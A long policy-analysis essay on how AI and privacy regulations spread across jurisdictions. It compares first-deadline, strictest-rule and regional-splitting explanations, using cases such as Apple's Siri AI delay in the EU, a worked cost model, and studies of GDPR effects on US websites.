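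Citing a law also takes much less work than designing systems to comply with it. Hajdari reports that companies citing the Act tend to have a clear AI plan and board oversight, but even among those most engaged with it, fewer than one in four check whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Across the whole sample, 12.4% report a policy on human oversight of AI systems and 2.7% a formal register of their AI models. Some companies may do these things without disclosing them, so the true figures could be higher. But Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* describes large developers, who certainly know about the Act, sidestepping its duty to publish a summary of their training data.

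Even if every company meant what it wrote, the survey could not separate the effect of strictness from the effect of timing. The AI Act was the first broad AI law and also the strictest in a large market, so companies would be expected to cite it whether strictness or timing shaped their designs.

### When rules differ in kind

The strictest car exhaust rule is the one that allows the fewest grams of pollutant per mile. AI rules can't be ranked on a single scale like this. New York City requires an independent auditor for hiring tools, while the EU will let providers assess their own conformity. New York's rule is stricter about who does the checking, but the EU's is stricter about nearly everything else, so neither is the strictest overall.

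Siegmann and Anderljung answer that a rule needs to be stricter only on some dimensions to have an effect abroad. A company can build one product that meets the toughest requirement on each point, such as the EU's on logs and New York's on auditors. This works as long as the requirements are compatible. It also changes the claim, because the design then comes from several governments, mostly the EU, rather than from the single strictest rule.

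This argument fails where requirements conflict. Siegmann and Anderljung state that their model assumes a product meeting EU rules automatically meets everyone else's, and they accept that incompatible rules would undermine the Brussels effect. Rules on what an AI system may say are the most likely source of conflict, because one government may order a company to remove speech that another protects, and no single version of the system can satisfy both.

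Even for car exhaust limits, which are easy to rank by strictness, the strictest rule may not determine what companies build elsewhere. *Environmental regulation and the cross-border diffusion of new technology* (Dechezleprêtre, Neumayer and Perkins, 2015) compared emission standards between 1992 and 2007 with patents on the technology for meeting them. More of this technology moved between two countries when their standards became more similar, and the absolute strictness of the standards did not explain the flow. Patents are only a proxy for what companies build, but the finding suggests that a rule much stricter than all others may not affect designs abroad until other countries begin to catch up.

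## The view that no single rule sets the design

Critics reject the assumption, shared by the two views so far, that a company wants one design for the whole world and builds it to fit one rule. A company may sell different versions in different places, governments may keep revising their rules as they watch one another, or lawmakers may only write down a design that companies had already chosen. In any of these cases, neither the earliest rule nor the strictest explains what customers elsewhere get.

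### How companies split a product

Software companies can cheaply vary a product by place. An app can estimate a user's location from the internet address, the phone network or the country of the user's app-store account. A feature switch, a setting the program checks before showing a feature, then turns the feature on or off for that place. Apple treats such differences as routine, and its *macOS 27* page points customers to lists of the features available in their region or language.

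A company can also split an AI product by country without retraining the model. It can run the same model behind different instructions and filters, so that a chatbot refuses a request in one country and answers it in another.

Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can't switch anything off after people have downloaded them, but they can restrict use through the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to the versions that read images, although Europeans could still use other companies' products built on those versions.

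The simplest method is not to launch. The company loses sales but has no second version to build.

### Withheld launches

Apple has twice delayed AI features for iPhone users in the EU, as Stan (2026) recounts in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. The first set launched in October 2024 but didn't reach EU users until April 2025. The second delay affects Siri AI, a rebuilt version of Apple's voice assistant.

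On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law that makes the largest platforms give rivals equal access. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), regulators wanted any rival assistant to get direct access to users' private data, and control over other apps, as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple had proposed an EU-only intermediary, Trusted System Agent, that would let rival assistants reach the same functions as Siri, and wanted 18 months to roll it out, but the Commission refused.

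Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave a different account the next day, Chan (2026) reported in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*. He said that nothing in the DMA stopped Apple from launching new products, and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, which would have denied other AI agents an equal chance with iPhone users.

Apple's split closely follows the scope of the law. EU customers can use Siri AI on Macs and on Apple's headset, which the DMA's platform duties don't cover, but not on iPhones or iPads. They can't use it on the Apple Watch either, because the watch must be paired with an iPhone that has it.

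Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, discussed the problem with the EU's technology commissioner on 30 June, in talks that MacRumors (2026) described as "constructive". The feature was still missing in early November.

Observers disagree about Apple's motives. Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, reports Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman's view that Apple was using the delay to pressure the Commission. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) suggests that the law was a pretext, because Siri AI was probably unfinished and lacked many languages. Landes, in *Apple’s New Siri AI Won’t Reach EU iPhones This Year*, notes that China was also missing from the launch.

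Google's Gemini Spark agent, which can book appointments using a customer's browser and saved passwords, reached more than 160 countries in July 2026. *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria without giving a reason. Europeans pay the same subscription prices and get the other new features. Because Nigeria was also left out, EU law may not explain the whole gap.

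Giret (2026) reports in *Meta's New Muse AI Agent is Now Available in the EU* that Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the United States in September 2026 and in the EU in December. That delay is short, and a company might take three months over translation alone.

The Siri case does not fit either earlier view well. The DMA had bound Apple on the iPhone since March 2024, more than two years before Apple unveiled Siri AI, and it was stricter about sharing access with rivals than the rules in Apple's other large markets. If either the first deadline or the strictest rule had set the design, Apple would have built an assistant that shared its access with rivals everywhere. Instead, it offered to build an extra part for Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung had guessed in 2022 that much of the DMA would not spread, because companies could treat Europe separately. They also thought that the DMA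 and the EU's law on online platforms might affect how big companies deploy AI in Europe more than the AI Act would.

But all three companies held back only a feature built on a model, and none of them has announced a separately trained model for Europe. Nearly nine in ten language models still reached the EU without delay, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI.

### Comply, evade or leave

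Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game played in turns. A government decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade. If they evade, regulators either tolerate it or step up enforcement, for instance by applying the law to conduct abroad. Finally, companies can leave the market. A company that expects stricter enforcement has a reason to comply at its first move, so its choice depends on what it believes regulators will do later.

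The game can end with no regulation, with compliance, with some companies evading while others comply, or with withdrawal. Even compliance, the good outcome, involves splitting, because companies adapt their models and services to the regulating country's rules. The paper's example of withdrawal is Google and Meta leaving China over censorship, which fits Google better than Meta, since China blocked Facebook in 2009.

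Siri AI shows that companies don't always take these steps in this order. Apple held the feature back and kept negotiating. If Gurman is right, it did so to get a softer rule. This works only for a company whose absence customers would notice, and the maker of a CV-sorting tool probably couldn't count on that.

Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results when many governments regulate AI. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, or they may agree on common ones. One powerful jurisdiction may impose its rule on everyone by regulating "early and strictly", though this phrase doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of strictness. Or each country may insist on its own rules until companies have to build separate products.

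They expect an outcome between the first and the last, with governments guarding their independence in computing infrastructure and training data but cooperating where it benefits them. They consider a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term. Their academic article, *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), adds that countries with similar interests may form clubs with shared rules. These forecasts rest on a stylised model and examples from other fields, so they are more useful for identifying possible outcomes than for judging how likely each one is.

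### China's early rules

China's example is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the first binding deadline sets the design. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services, which carried penalties, took effect almost two years before the EU's duties on general-purpose models. If being first were enough, chatbots around the world should reflect the Chinese rules.

There is little sign that China's generative AI rules have shaped system design elsewhere, partly because of their scope. Article 2 covers services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there, so it had no Chinese product to adapt. No company would want to voluntarily apply the best-known duty, that generated content reflect "core socialist values", to its products abroad.

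ByteDance is a cleaner test because it serves both China and Europe. Since 1 March 2022, China's rules on recommendation algorithms have required apps, including ByteDance's Chinese video app, Douyin, to let people turn personalised recommendations off. By then ByteDance knew how to build the feature. Yet TikTok, ByteDance's app for the rest of the world, announced an equivalent switch for European users only in August 2023, when the EU's law on online platforms was about to require one.

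Defenders of the first-deadline view can cite Smuha's condition that the early regulator must have a large market open to foreign trade. China's market is large, but most American AI companies don't operate there, so few exporters could apply its rules to their products at home. This defense preserves the view but makes timing secondary, because a deadline would matter only among markets that companies already serve with one product.

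Chinese exports complicate this view a little. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish model weights that anyone can download, and the models keep the behavior they learned in training. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 model because the original avoided questions politically sensitive in China. That September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did.

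So Chinese rules on speech can reach users abroad through a model's training, even though the 2023 rules don't require it there. But Perplexity could remove much of the effect by further training, and China censored the internet long before 2023, so the generative AI deadline may not be the cause. I have found nothing comparable for the filing and security-review duties, which stay with the service in China. (China's 2025 labelling rule may travel further, since labelled images do.)

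### Regulators that learn from one another

Crum's argument is more about laws than products. He expects governments to borrow selectively from one another, and he bases this on the idea of experimentalist governance, which he takes from the scholars Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. The idea describes independent governments that face the same problem, don't know which tools work best and have no central authority above them. Their rules may converge over time, or remain distinct where their circumstances differ.

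Crum thinks the AI Act fits this description because so little of it is fixed. He finds concrete rules mainly in the bans, the EU register of AI systems and the notices that tell people they are dealing with AI. Most of the rest is procedure. The maker of a high-risk system has to run a risk-management process, document its choices and, in most cases, certify its own compliance. Standards bodies fill in the technical detail for these systems, and codes of practice written with AI companies, academics and civil society do the same for general-purpose models. Regulators impose fines only after a long exchange with the company.

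The Act also contains two strategies. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, a category that legislators added after ChatGPT appeared. Crum thinks one strategy may come to dominate, but a government that wanted to copy the EU would have to guess which one.

His reasoning is stronger about lawmakers than about companies. Other governments can copy procedures, as many did with the GDPR, which also relies heavily on records and assessments. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the duties most likely to spread through products included risk management and record-keeping, which are procedural too.

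Crum also argues that companies can easily vary AI products by market, since customers can swap one model for another and many suppliers will compete to serve them. That doesn't follow, because a market of small suppliers may contain fewer companies able to pay for two versions. Apple can afford a separate European version more easily than a start-up can.

The EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules is weak evidence that regulators learn from one another. Legislators blamed the delay on late standards, and Crum himself reports that pressure from Washington and from companies had led the Commission to consider a pause. Evidence of learning would have to show that a government changed its rule because of results in another country.

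### Rules that record existing practice

A design can also come before any rule. In January 2019, months before Merkel asked for a European AI law, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed "model cards", short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Large developers were publishing such documents years before the EU's documentation duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Several had also adopted safety frameworks before any law required them.

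Legislators have practical reasons to write into law what companies already do. The companies know the technology, and a familiar duty is easier to define and draws less opposition. Crum adds that AI companies may want regulation because they can't win customers' trust in their products on their own. Lancieri and colleagues offer another explanation, regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to serve their own interests. They say the French developer Mistral partly managed this in the EU.

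This account fails where a law requires something new. Large developers have published model documentation fairly readily but avoided the AI Act's duty to summarise their training data, which many had kept private. The DMA didn't copy Apple's existing practice either.

Cause and effect are harder to establish, because companies sometimes adopt a practice when they see a law coming or hope to make one unnecessary. A feature that predates a law's deadline may still exist because of the draft. Model cards are a good example of a practice that began independently, partly because they predate the Commission's 2021 proposal by more than two years.

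### What each version predicts

If companies mostly split their products, new features should arrive late or in reduced form where a rule applies, and the gaps should match the rule's exact scope, as they do between the iPhone and the Mac. The date a rule takes effect would then help predict launches where it applies and almost nothing elsewhere. Our CV-sorting company would give New York employers an audit and European employers extra logs, and sell the product without either in Texas. A rule would change products worldwide only when it applied to something expensive to split, such as training data.

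If regulators learn from one another, later laws should keep some parts of earlier ones and drop others for reasons their drafters can explain, and the early laws should change in response. The order in which the laws take effect would matter because the first government to regulate would supply evidence for the others. The CV-sorting company would benefit from making its logging and testing adjustable, since it could not count on any rule staying the same.

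If lawmakers write existing practice into law, the required features should appear in products before the first draft of the law, and companies should respond to the deadline with more paperwork than engineering. The CV-sorting company would already keep logs to find its own errors, and its product would be much the same if the New York and EU dates were swapped. A rush of redesign in the months before a deadline would be evidence against this account.

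## Where the views part: a worked cost comparison

The three views disagree partly about costs, so this section works through an example with invented numbers. Only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose a company faces two rules. Rule A takes effect first and is milder, as New York City's audit law was for the CV-sorting company. Rule B takes effect a few years later and is stricter, like the EU's duties for hiring tools. Building the product to meet A costs 10 units. Building it to meet B from the start costs 16, and that product also satisfies A.

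If the company builds to A and B then takes effect, the cost of converting the product depends on its existing design. B may only add to that design. For instance, the company may already log every candidate's score for the New York audit, and B may require it to log more kinds of events. Converting then costs 9. But if the company stored only the totals for each group of candidates, which is enough for the audit, and B requires a record of every decision, then B conflicts with the design and converting costs 20. This is more than building to B from scratch, because the company also has to remove the old design and move its existing customers over.

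The two laws are still compatible in both cases. What B contradicts is the way the company chose to meet A.

### Whether to build for the later rule early

Let *p* be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that B will bind on time. If the company builds to A, it pays 10 now and has a chance *p* of paying for the conversion later. Building to B at once is therefore cheaper when

16 < 10 + *p* × conversion cost

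If B only adds to the design, this means a *p* above 6/9, or about 0.67. If B contradicts the design, it means a *p* above 6/20, or 0.30.

| Chance that B binds on time | Build to B at once | Build to A, if B would add to the design | Build to A, if B would contradict the design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 16 | 17.2 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 11.8 | 14 |

Now suppose news of a delay cuts *p* from 0.8 to 0.5, as the EU's proposal to postpone its high-risk rules may have done for some companies in late 2025. A company that expects B to add to its design stops building to B and builds to A instead, while one that expects a contradiction still builds to B.

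This counts slightly against the first-deadline view. High switching costs kept typists on QWERTY, but here they lead a company to avoid the early choice if it expects the later rule. The companies that get locked in are those that thought B unlikely or didn't consider it.

The economist Jackson Dorsey built a similar model for power plants in *Waiting on the Courts* (2017). Companies pay a price for each unit of pollution, and that price may rise later. They can install a scrubber, which is expensive and permanent but makes further cuts cheap, or burn cleaner coal, which costs more per unit of pollution avoided but commits them to very little. The model predicts that when a price rise becomes less likely, companies install fewer scrubbers now, and more later if the price rises after all.

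Dorsey tested this on a 2005 US rule to cut sulphur dioxide from coal plants in eastern states. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that they should be exempt, so plants there were less certain to face the rule than plants in other covered states. Owners of plants in these three states installed fewer scrubbers and bought cleaner coal. In December 2008 the court exempted Minnesota but not the other two, and plants in Florida and Texas then became relatively more likely to install scrubbers. The published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), found that plants less likely to face the rule cut pollution 13% less on average, and that the uncertainty added $124 million to compliance costs.

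Scrubbers are harder to undo than most software, so the effect could be weaker for AI companies. *Waiting or Acting*, a study of polluting firms in the United States, also conflicts with the scrubber finding, since it found that firms responded to uncertain environmental rules by doing more green research instead of waiting. Both findings can be right, because research gives a company more choices later, while installing a scrubber leaves it with fewer. An AI company unsure about B might prototype the logging system without rebuilding its product around it.

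### Converting everywhere or in one region

Now suppose the company has built to A, and B has taken effect in one region and only adds to the design. The company can convert the product everywhere for 9 units. Customers outside the region then get a slightly worse product, say because a person has to approve each rejection, and this costs the company 1 unit a year. The total over four years is 13 units.

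The company can instead make a regional version. This costs 5 up front, because the company converts only part of the system and moves only some customers, plus *m* a year to test and maintain two versions. The total over four years is 5 + 4*m*, so the company makes a regional version when *m* is below 2.

The lost function matters as much as the upkeep. If it costs *f* a year instead of 1, the company splits when *m* is below 1 + *f*. A company with ten times as many customers outside the region might lose 10 a year, and would then split even if upkeep cost 10. This fits the legal scholar Frankenreiter's prediction, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, that smaller companies are more likely than bigger ones to follow the strictest rule everywhere. Among companies of similar size, he expects this to be more common for those that earn more of their revenue in the strict region, since they have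 less to lose elsewhere.

Upkeep can be very low. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of Tesla, which used a software update to limit its Autopilot in Europe after driver-assistance rules changed there, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. If the rule requires "early forking", where a separate model is trained for one region, both the 5 and the *m* would be far too low.

Enforcement affects both steps. A company that would convert only if it expected a regulator to act can multiply *p* by the chance of enforcement. If *p* is 0.8 and the chance of enforcement is 0.5, the result is 0.4, which is too low to justify building to B early unless B would contradict the design. Strict enforcement also makes splitting more expensive. As Siegmann and Anderljung point out, a company that risks a large fine for mistaking a European customer for a foreign one will spend more on checking where its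 customers are. They still expected these checks to be cheap, because a good-faith effort would probably be enough.

The possibility of splitting also changes the earlier decision. If a regional version costs 5 plus 0.5 a year, or 7 in total, a company that builds to A pays at most 17, even if B is certain. Building to B at once costs at least 20, made up of 16 plus at least 4 in lost function outside the region. The company should therefore build to A whatever it believes about B's date. When regional versions are this cheap, the first deadline decides what the company builds first, but B never reaches customers outside the region.

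### Four points of dispute

So the views differ on how costly regional versions are, whether later rules add to or contradict earlier designs, whether companies believe later dates will hold, and whether the design existed before the rule.

Both the first-deadline view and the strictest-rule view depend on regional versions being expensive. The best evidence is a comparison of the same product in two places while only one of them has the rule. If the versions differ, the company found splitting worthwhile. If they are the same, splitting may have been too expensive, or the company may have found that customers elsewhere like the feature. Frankenreiter separates this voluntary compliance from compliance that saves the cost of a second version. A company that complies voluntarily can sell both versions side by side and can change its mind more easily. It would also help to know whether small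 companies comply worldwide more often than large ones, as he predicts.

If two laws contradict each other, rather than one adding to the other, the company has to offer separate versions of its product, however much they cost to maintain. Rules on what an AI system may say can conflict in this way.

Hiring laws may also conflict, though less severely. According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), New York City requires companies to measure how often a tool selects people from each demographic group, Colorado requires impact assessments without naming a measure, and the EU requires attention to bias in the data without defining fairness. The paper warns that these approaches may favour incompatible definitions of fairness. For example, a tool tuned to select men and women at equal rates can make more mistakes about one group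 than the other. But New York doesn't require a particular result, so a company could report selection rates there and still tune its tool some other way.

Comparing the laws' texts shows only whether one product could satisfy them all. To find out whether the later rule conflicted with actual designs, researchers would need to see whether engineers extended or replaced their existing systems at the second deadline.

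The strictest-rule view needs companies to believe in the later dates (a high *p*), and the first-deadline view does better when they don't. Dated evidence, such as release notes, job adverts for compliance engineers and contracts with auditors, is more useful than a company's statement that it follows a law. A postponement is a good test. If companies were building for the old date, some should have slowed down when the delay became likely, and those expecting only to add to their design should have slowed down most. Dorsey's method would be a stronger test, but it needs companies that face the same rule with different chances of escaping it.

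Suppose the CV-sorting company kept logs that satisfied A before A existed, so meeting A costs it nothing. It can convert to B now for 9, or wait and pay 9 with probability *p*. Waiting never costs more, so the company does nothing until B arrives, and its product is the same as if A had never passed. Anyone who looked at the product only after A's deadline would credit A with the logs. Researchers could check versions of the product from before the rule's first draft, as well as products the rule never covered. If either has the same feature, the rule probably didn't cause it.

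### What the model leaves out

The company in this example has to choose a design immediately, though a real company can sometimes wait. *Wait and See* (Stokey, 2016) models companies that are unsure about a coming tax change. If they expect an answer soon, they delay investments they can't reverse, then invest in a burst once they know. An AI company could do the same by postponing a launch or meeting A with a temporary patch, but this example doesn't account for that.

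The model also treats a cost in 2027 as equal to a cost in 2023, whereas Dorsey's version discounts later costs. At 7% a year over four and a half years, a conversion that costs 9 has a present value of about 6.6. The company would then need to think B about 90% likely, instead of 67%, before building to it early. A long gap between two deadlines therefore favours designing for the first.

The company also does not know exactly what B requires, since the technical standards may arrive late, as they did in the EU. If it guesses wrong about a missing standard, it pays for some work twice. If that risk raises the cost of building to B early from 16 to 19, then building early is not worthwhile when B would only add to the design, even if the company is certain of the date.

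A rule that misses its date usually still takes effect later, but in the model a late B never does. A sixteen-month delay might save a company very little if it plans to sell the product for ten years. An exemption for existing systems could save the company more, because it might replace the product before it ever has to convert it.

The comparison also leaves out other companies. As in Arthur's model, suppliers and auditors may settle on designs made for A, which would raise the cost of converting. Companies that have built for A can also lobby to soften B, which would lower the cost of having chosen A.

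Finally, a single company may not control the whole product. A hiring tool can combine one supplier's CV reader with another's ranking algorithm. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* describes a case in which the CV reader's supplier has an audit for New York and the ranking algorithm's supplier has paperwork for Colorado. The employer has to combine the audit and the paperwork, and no rule covers how to do so. If the suppliers plan differently for B, the employer ends up with a product that nobody designed for either rule.

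## Evidence from privacy law

Privacy law has a longer record than AI law. Governments have regulated computerised personal data since 1970, long enough to show which laws other legislators copied. The best known of these laws, the GDPR, started to apply on a single day, 25 May 2018, and researchers recorded what websites did before and after that date.

### The first statutes and the model that spread

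The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Privacy Law and History* (2013). Sweden passed the first national law in 1973. It applied from 1 July, with a one-year transition, according to *Appendix B* of a US government report from that year. West Germany followed in 1977 and France in 1978.

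By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws*. The GDPR began to apply 45 years after the Swedish law, yet Greenleaf called it the most important single influence on new and revised laws in most places, according to MLex's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows*. He added that countries copy very different parts of it. IAPP sees a strong GDPR influence in the first comprehensive privacy laws of Brazil, Thailand, China, Saudi Arabia and India.

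The early laws made poor templates for reasons mostly unrelated to their dates. Hesse's law bound only public authorities in the state. Sweden's required anyone keeping a computer register of personal data to apply for a permit, but the country had only eight million people. Neither law gave a foreign company much reason to change a product. Legislators had not settled on a vocabulary either. *Privacy and the Protection of Personal Data Avant la Lettre* (González Fuster, 2014) describes how Hesse wrote about *Datenschutz*, which translates as "data protection", while Sweden passed a "Data Act". Hesse's term has lasted much better than its rules, and "data protection" is now part of the GDPR's name.

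The EU did have a head start of a kind. By 2013, five years before the GDPR applied, its 1995 Data Protection Directive had already shaped many laws inside and outside Europe (Schwartz, *The EU-U.S. Privacy Collision*). A country that had borrowed from the directive could update its law when the EU did, which is easier than starting again. Albania, for example, replaced its 2008 law with a GDPR-aligned one that entered into force in February 2025, according to CEPA's map of GDPR-style laws. Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* concludes that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones. The EU's early influence may therefore have led other countries to keep following its rules as they changed.

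Trade gave foreign legislatures another reason to stay close to the GDPR. The EU lets personal data flow freely to a foreign country only after finding its protection adequate, and CEPA lists keeping data flowing with Europe among the motives for copying the law. Frankenreiter notes a disagreement about how much pressure this involves, since Schwartz has described the negotiations as collaborative. The AI Act has no comparable procedure, so the GDPR's success with foreign legislatures is weak evidence of what the AI Act will achieve.

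### When the first law did become the model

California's breach-notification law is the best counterexample. When it took effect on 1 July 2003, no other state required businesses to tell people that someone had obtained their unencrypted personal data. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold records to identity thieves, wrote to about 35,000 Californians, the only people it had a legal duty to tell. Attorneys general in other states objected, and the company then wrote to about 110,000 more people elsewhere. Many states passed their own laws that year, and by 2018 all fifty had one.

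ChoicePoint at first notified only Californians, since sending letters to one state costs less than sending them to all fifty. California's law spread because people in other states could see that Californians had a right they lacked. It was also short and easy to copy, and legislators had no older rule to replace and no rival model to choose from. Many states weakened it, for instance by not requiring notice when a company judged that harm was unlikely.

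The EU followed California in 2009, when legislators required telecoms providers to report data breaches. The GDPR extended this duty to almost every organisation that handles personal data, with 72 hours to tell the regulator. Nearly all of California's trading partners now have some form of the rule it introduced first. Hesse's law was also the first of its kind, but it was harder to adopt elsewhere. Two cases can't establish a general pattern, but they suggest that an early rule is more likely to become the model when it is small and self-contained.

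### What companies promised their American customers

The GDPR covers businesses in the EU and foreign businesses that target people there. It generally doesn't cover an American website dealing with an American customer, so any GDPR protection the customer receives is evidence of de facto spread.

In spring 2018, Google and Facebook announced GDPR-style privacy policies for users everywhere. Many commentators took this as proof of a Brussels effect, and Bradford has called the effect particularly strong in data privacy. Non-divisibility is the one of her five conditions for the effect that is in doubt here.

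Frankenreiter checked whether Google and Facebook were typical. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites once a week from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these websites, 357 were American or other non-European services popular in the United States. To capture the American versions of the policies, he downloaded them from inside the United States or through a connection that appeared to be there.

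The deadline led many US sites to revise their privacy policies. Between April and July 2018, half of the US sites replaced or added at least a tenth of their policy text, compared with 5.6% over three months the previous winter. But 37% added nothing, and only 66 of the 357 rewrote their policies as thoroughly as Google and Facebook had. The average US policy grew by 17%, compared with 60% for the European comparison sites.

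New text does not necessarily bring new rights, so Frankenreiter also had the policies of 150 US sites and 96 European ones coded by hand. The coders looked for nine things the GDPR requires, such as a right to have data erased, and recorded whether each applied to everyone or only to Europeans. In October 2018:

- 52 of the 150 US sites (34.7%) met most of the nine requirements for visitors from the EU.
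- 10 of the 150 (6.7%) met most of them for visitors from the United States.

About one in five of the sites that largely complied for Europeans also did so for Americans. Pinterest showed all visitors the same policy but limited the rights to see, correct and delete data to users in Europe. Amazon rewrote the policies on its European sites but not on its American one. In April 2018 Airbnb let any user request erasure, but the following January it limited the clause to "certain jurisdictions".

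Even under Facebook's worldwide policy, European users had to switch facial recognition on, while the company switched it on automatically for many Americans. The US Federal Trade Commission included this in the allegations behind its $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019. An American company that promises GDPR rights to everyone can thus face penalties at home for breaking the promise, which is a good reason to limit the promise to Europe.

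EU legislators adopted the GDPR in April 2016, giving businesses two years to prepare. In the same data, only 4 of the 96 European sites met most of the nine requirements on 2 April 2018, seven weeks before the application date. By October, 73 did. This supports the claim that companies respond to the date a law applies, not the date it is adopted, at least for what they publish. They may have changed their internal systems earlier and updated the text last.

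In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) hand-coded the privacy policies of 177 firms that served both markets and found that 75% used the same policy on their US and EU websites. This is compatible with Frankenreiter's finding that 6.7% of sites gave Americans most of the rights, because a shared policy can contain different rights for different readers, as Pinterest's did, and can also fall short of the GDPR for everyone. In an interview for NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, the two scholars stressed that compliance was imperfect even in the EU.

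### Why some companies extended the rules

Frankenreiter predicted from the cost explanation that smaller sites and sites with more European visitors would comply worldwide more often. Neither prediction held among the 70 US sites that had strengthened their policies for at least some users.

Larger sites were more likely to treat Americans and Europeans alike. His model gave an online shop with 22 million monthly visits a 24% chance of doing so, and a similar shop with 113 million visits a 40% chance. A dating or adult site the size of the smaller shop had an 81% chance. The share of European visitors made no reliable difference.

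Frankenreiter's explanation is that people care more about privacy on such sites, so operators use strong policies to win customers. The largest companies may have had a similar motive, or may have wanted to persuade American regulators that the country didn't need a new law. The estimates are rough because the sample has only 70 sites, with a handful in some categories, but the result for size is the opposite of what we would expect if the cost explanation were right.

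Marotta-Wurgler and Davis consider their evidence consistent with that explanation. They found that firms were more likely to extend the terms that were cheap to comply with. The strongest predictor was whether a firm had an office in the EU, and they suggest that European staff and in-house lawyers persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously. An EU office can also bring more of a company's data handling under the GDPR by law, so legal duty may explain part of this pattern. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found no support for the idea that firms extend the rules for fear of a penalty if an EU resident uses the American site.

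The disagreement comes partly from combining the cost of maintaining two policies (*m* in the worked cost comparison) with the money a company gives up by granting Americans rights over their data (*f*). A company can keep both low by using a single policy with a clause that reserves some rights for Europeans, as many did.

### What websites did with visitors' data

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) measured what websites did rather than what their privacy policies promised. When someone opens a web page, the page usually contacts other companies' servers, for instance to load adverts or count visitors. Some of those companies reply with a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same browser later. The study tracked these contacts on 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018.

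They sorted the sites by where the owner was and whom the site served, then estimated how much the number of outside domains contacted changed immediately after the GDPR applied:

| Site's owner | Audience | Sites | Does the GDPR apply? | All outside domains | Outside domains that set cookies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the EU | In the EU | 21,527 | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Elsewhere | 7,600 | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
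| Outside the EU | In the EU | 12,973 | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Elsewhere | 68,567 | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is the evidence for de facto spread, and the effect is small. These sites contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a fall of 2.2% is roughly a third of one domain per site. By November 2018 these sites were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR, and their use of third-party cookies had returned to its earlier level by October.

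Third-party cookies then fell again for all four groups. Apple had just released a version of its Safari browser that blocked cross-site tracking cookies, and Mozilla did something similar with Firefox in late October. Peukert and colleagues can't prove the cause, but they suspect websites or their suppliers were responding to pressure from browser changes like these. If they are right, two browser makers affected sites that the GDPR had influenced for only a few months.

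The first drop may not have been entirely due to spread either. Every site in the world faced the same event on the same day, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Many owners outside the EU were also unsure whether the GDPR covered them, and some may have cut back out of caution and relaxed later. Less popular sites made most of the changes, which fits this explanation because small sites have fewer lawyers to settle the question. This pattern differs from Frankenreiter's finding that bigger sites extended more rights to Americans. He studied formal rights on some of the most visited sites in the United States, where a generous policy is good publicity, while hardly any visitors notice how many servers a page contacts.

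Seven years later, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Global Web, Local Privacy*. In January 2025 they opened the same 525 popular .com sites from computers in ten countries, waited 60 seconds without clicking anything, and counted connections to known tracking companies. The 420 sites that loaded everywhere made an average of 4.8 connections in the two EU countries, Germany and Spain, and 9.7 in the other eight. The United States, tested from California, had the highest average at 11.7.

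By 2025, these sites had a version with less tracking and could have offered it to Australians or Brazilians with little new engineering. They mostly didn't do so, presumably because tracking earns advertising money. In 2018, The Washington Post sold European readers a tracking-free subscription that it didn't show to visitors from the United States.

Yu and colleagues call the result a "Brussels shield", meaning that EU law protects people in Europe and does much less for people elsewhere. They found a moderate Brussels effect in cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept tracking. Of the 420 sites, 119 (28%) showed one in all ten countries. That figure probably overstates the EU's influence, because the researchers counted any on-screen notice about data collection and all ten countries had their own privacy statutes by then. Another 68 sites showed banners only in Germany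 and Spain, which is clear evidence of splitting.

### Enforcement

Brazil's privacy law closely follows the GDPR, and both Brazil and South Korea require consent before tracking. Visitors in those countries still encountered more trackers than visitors in Germany or Spain. Among the most popular sites with South Korean addresses, 76% contacted at least one tracker and under 2% showed a banner. The number of countries with GDPR-style laws is therefore a poor guide to how their websites behave.

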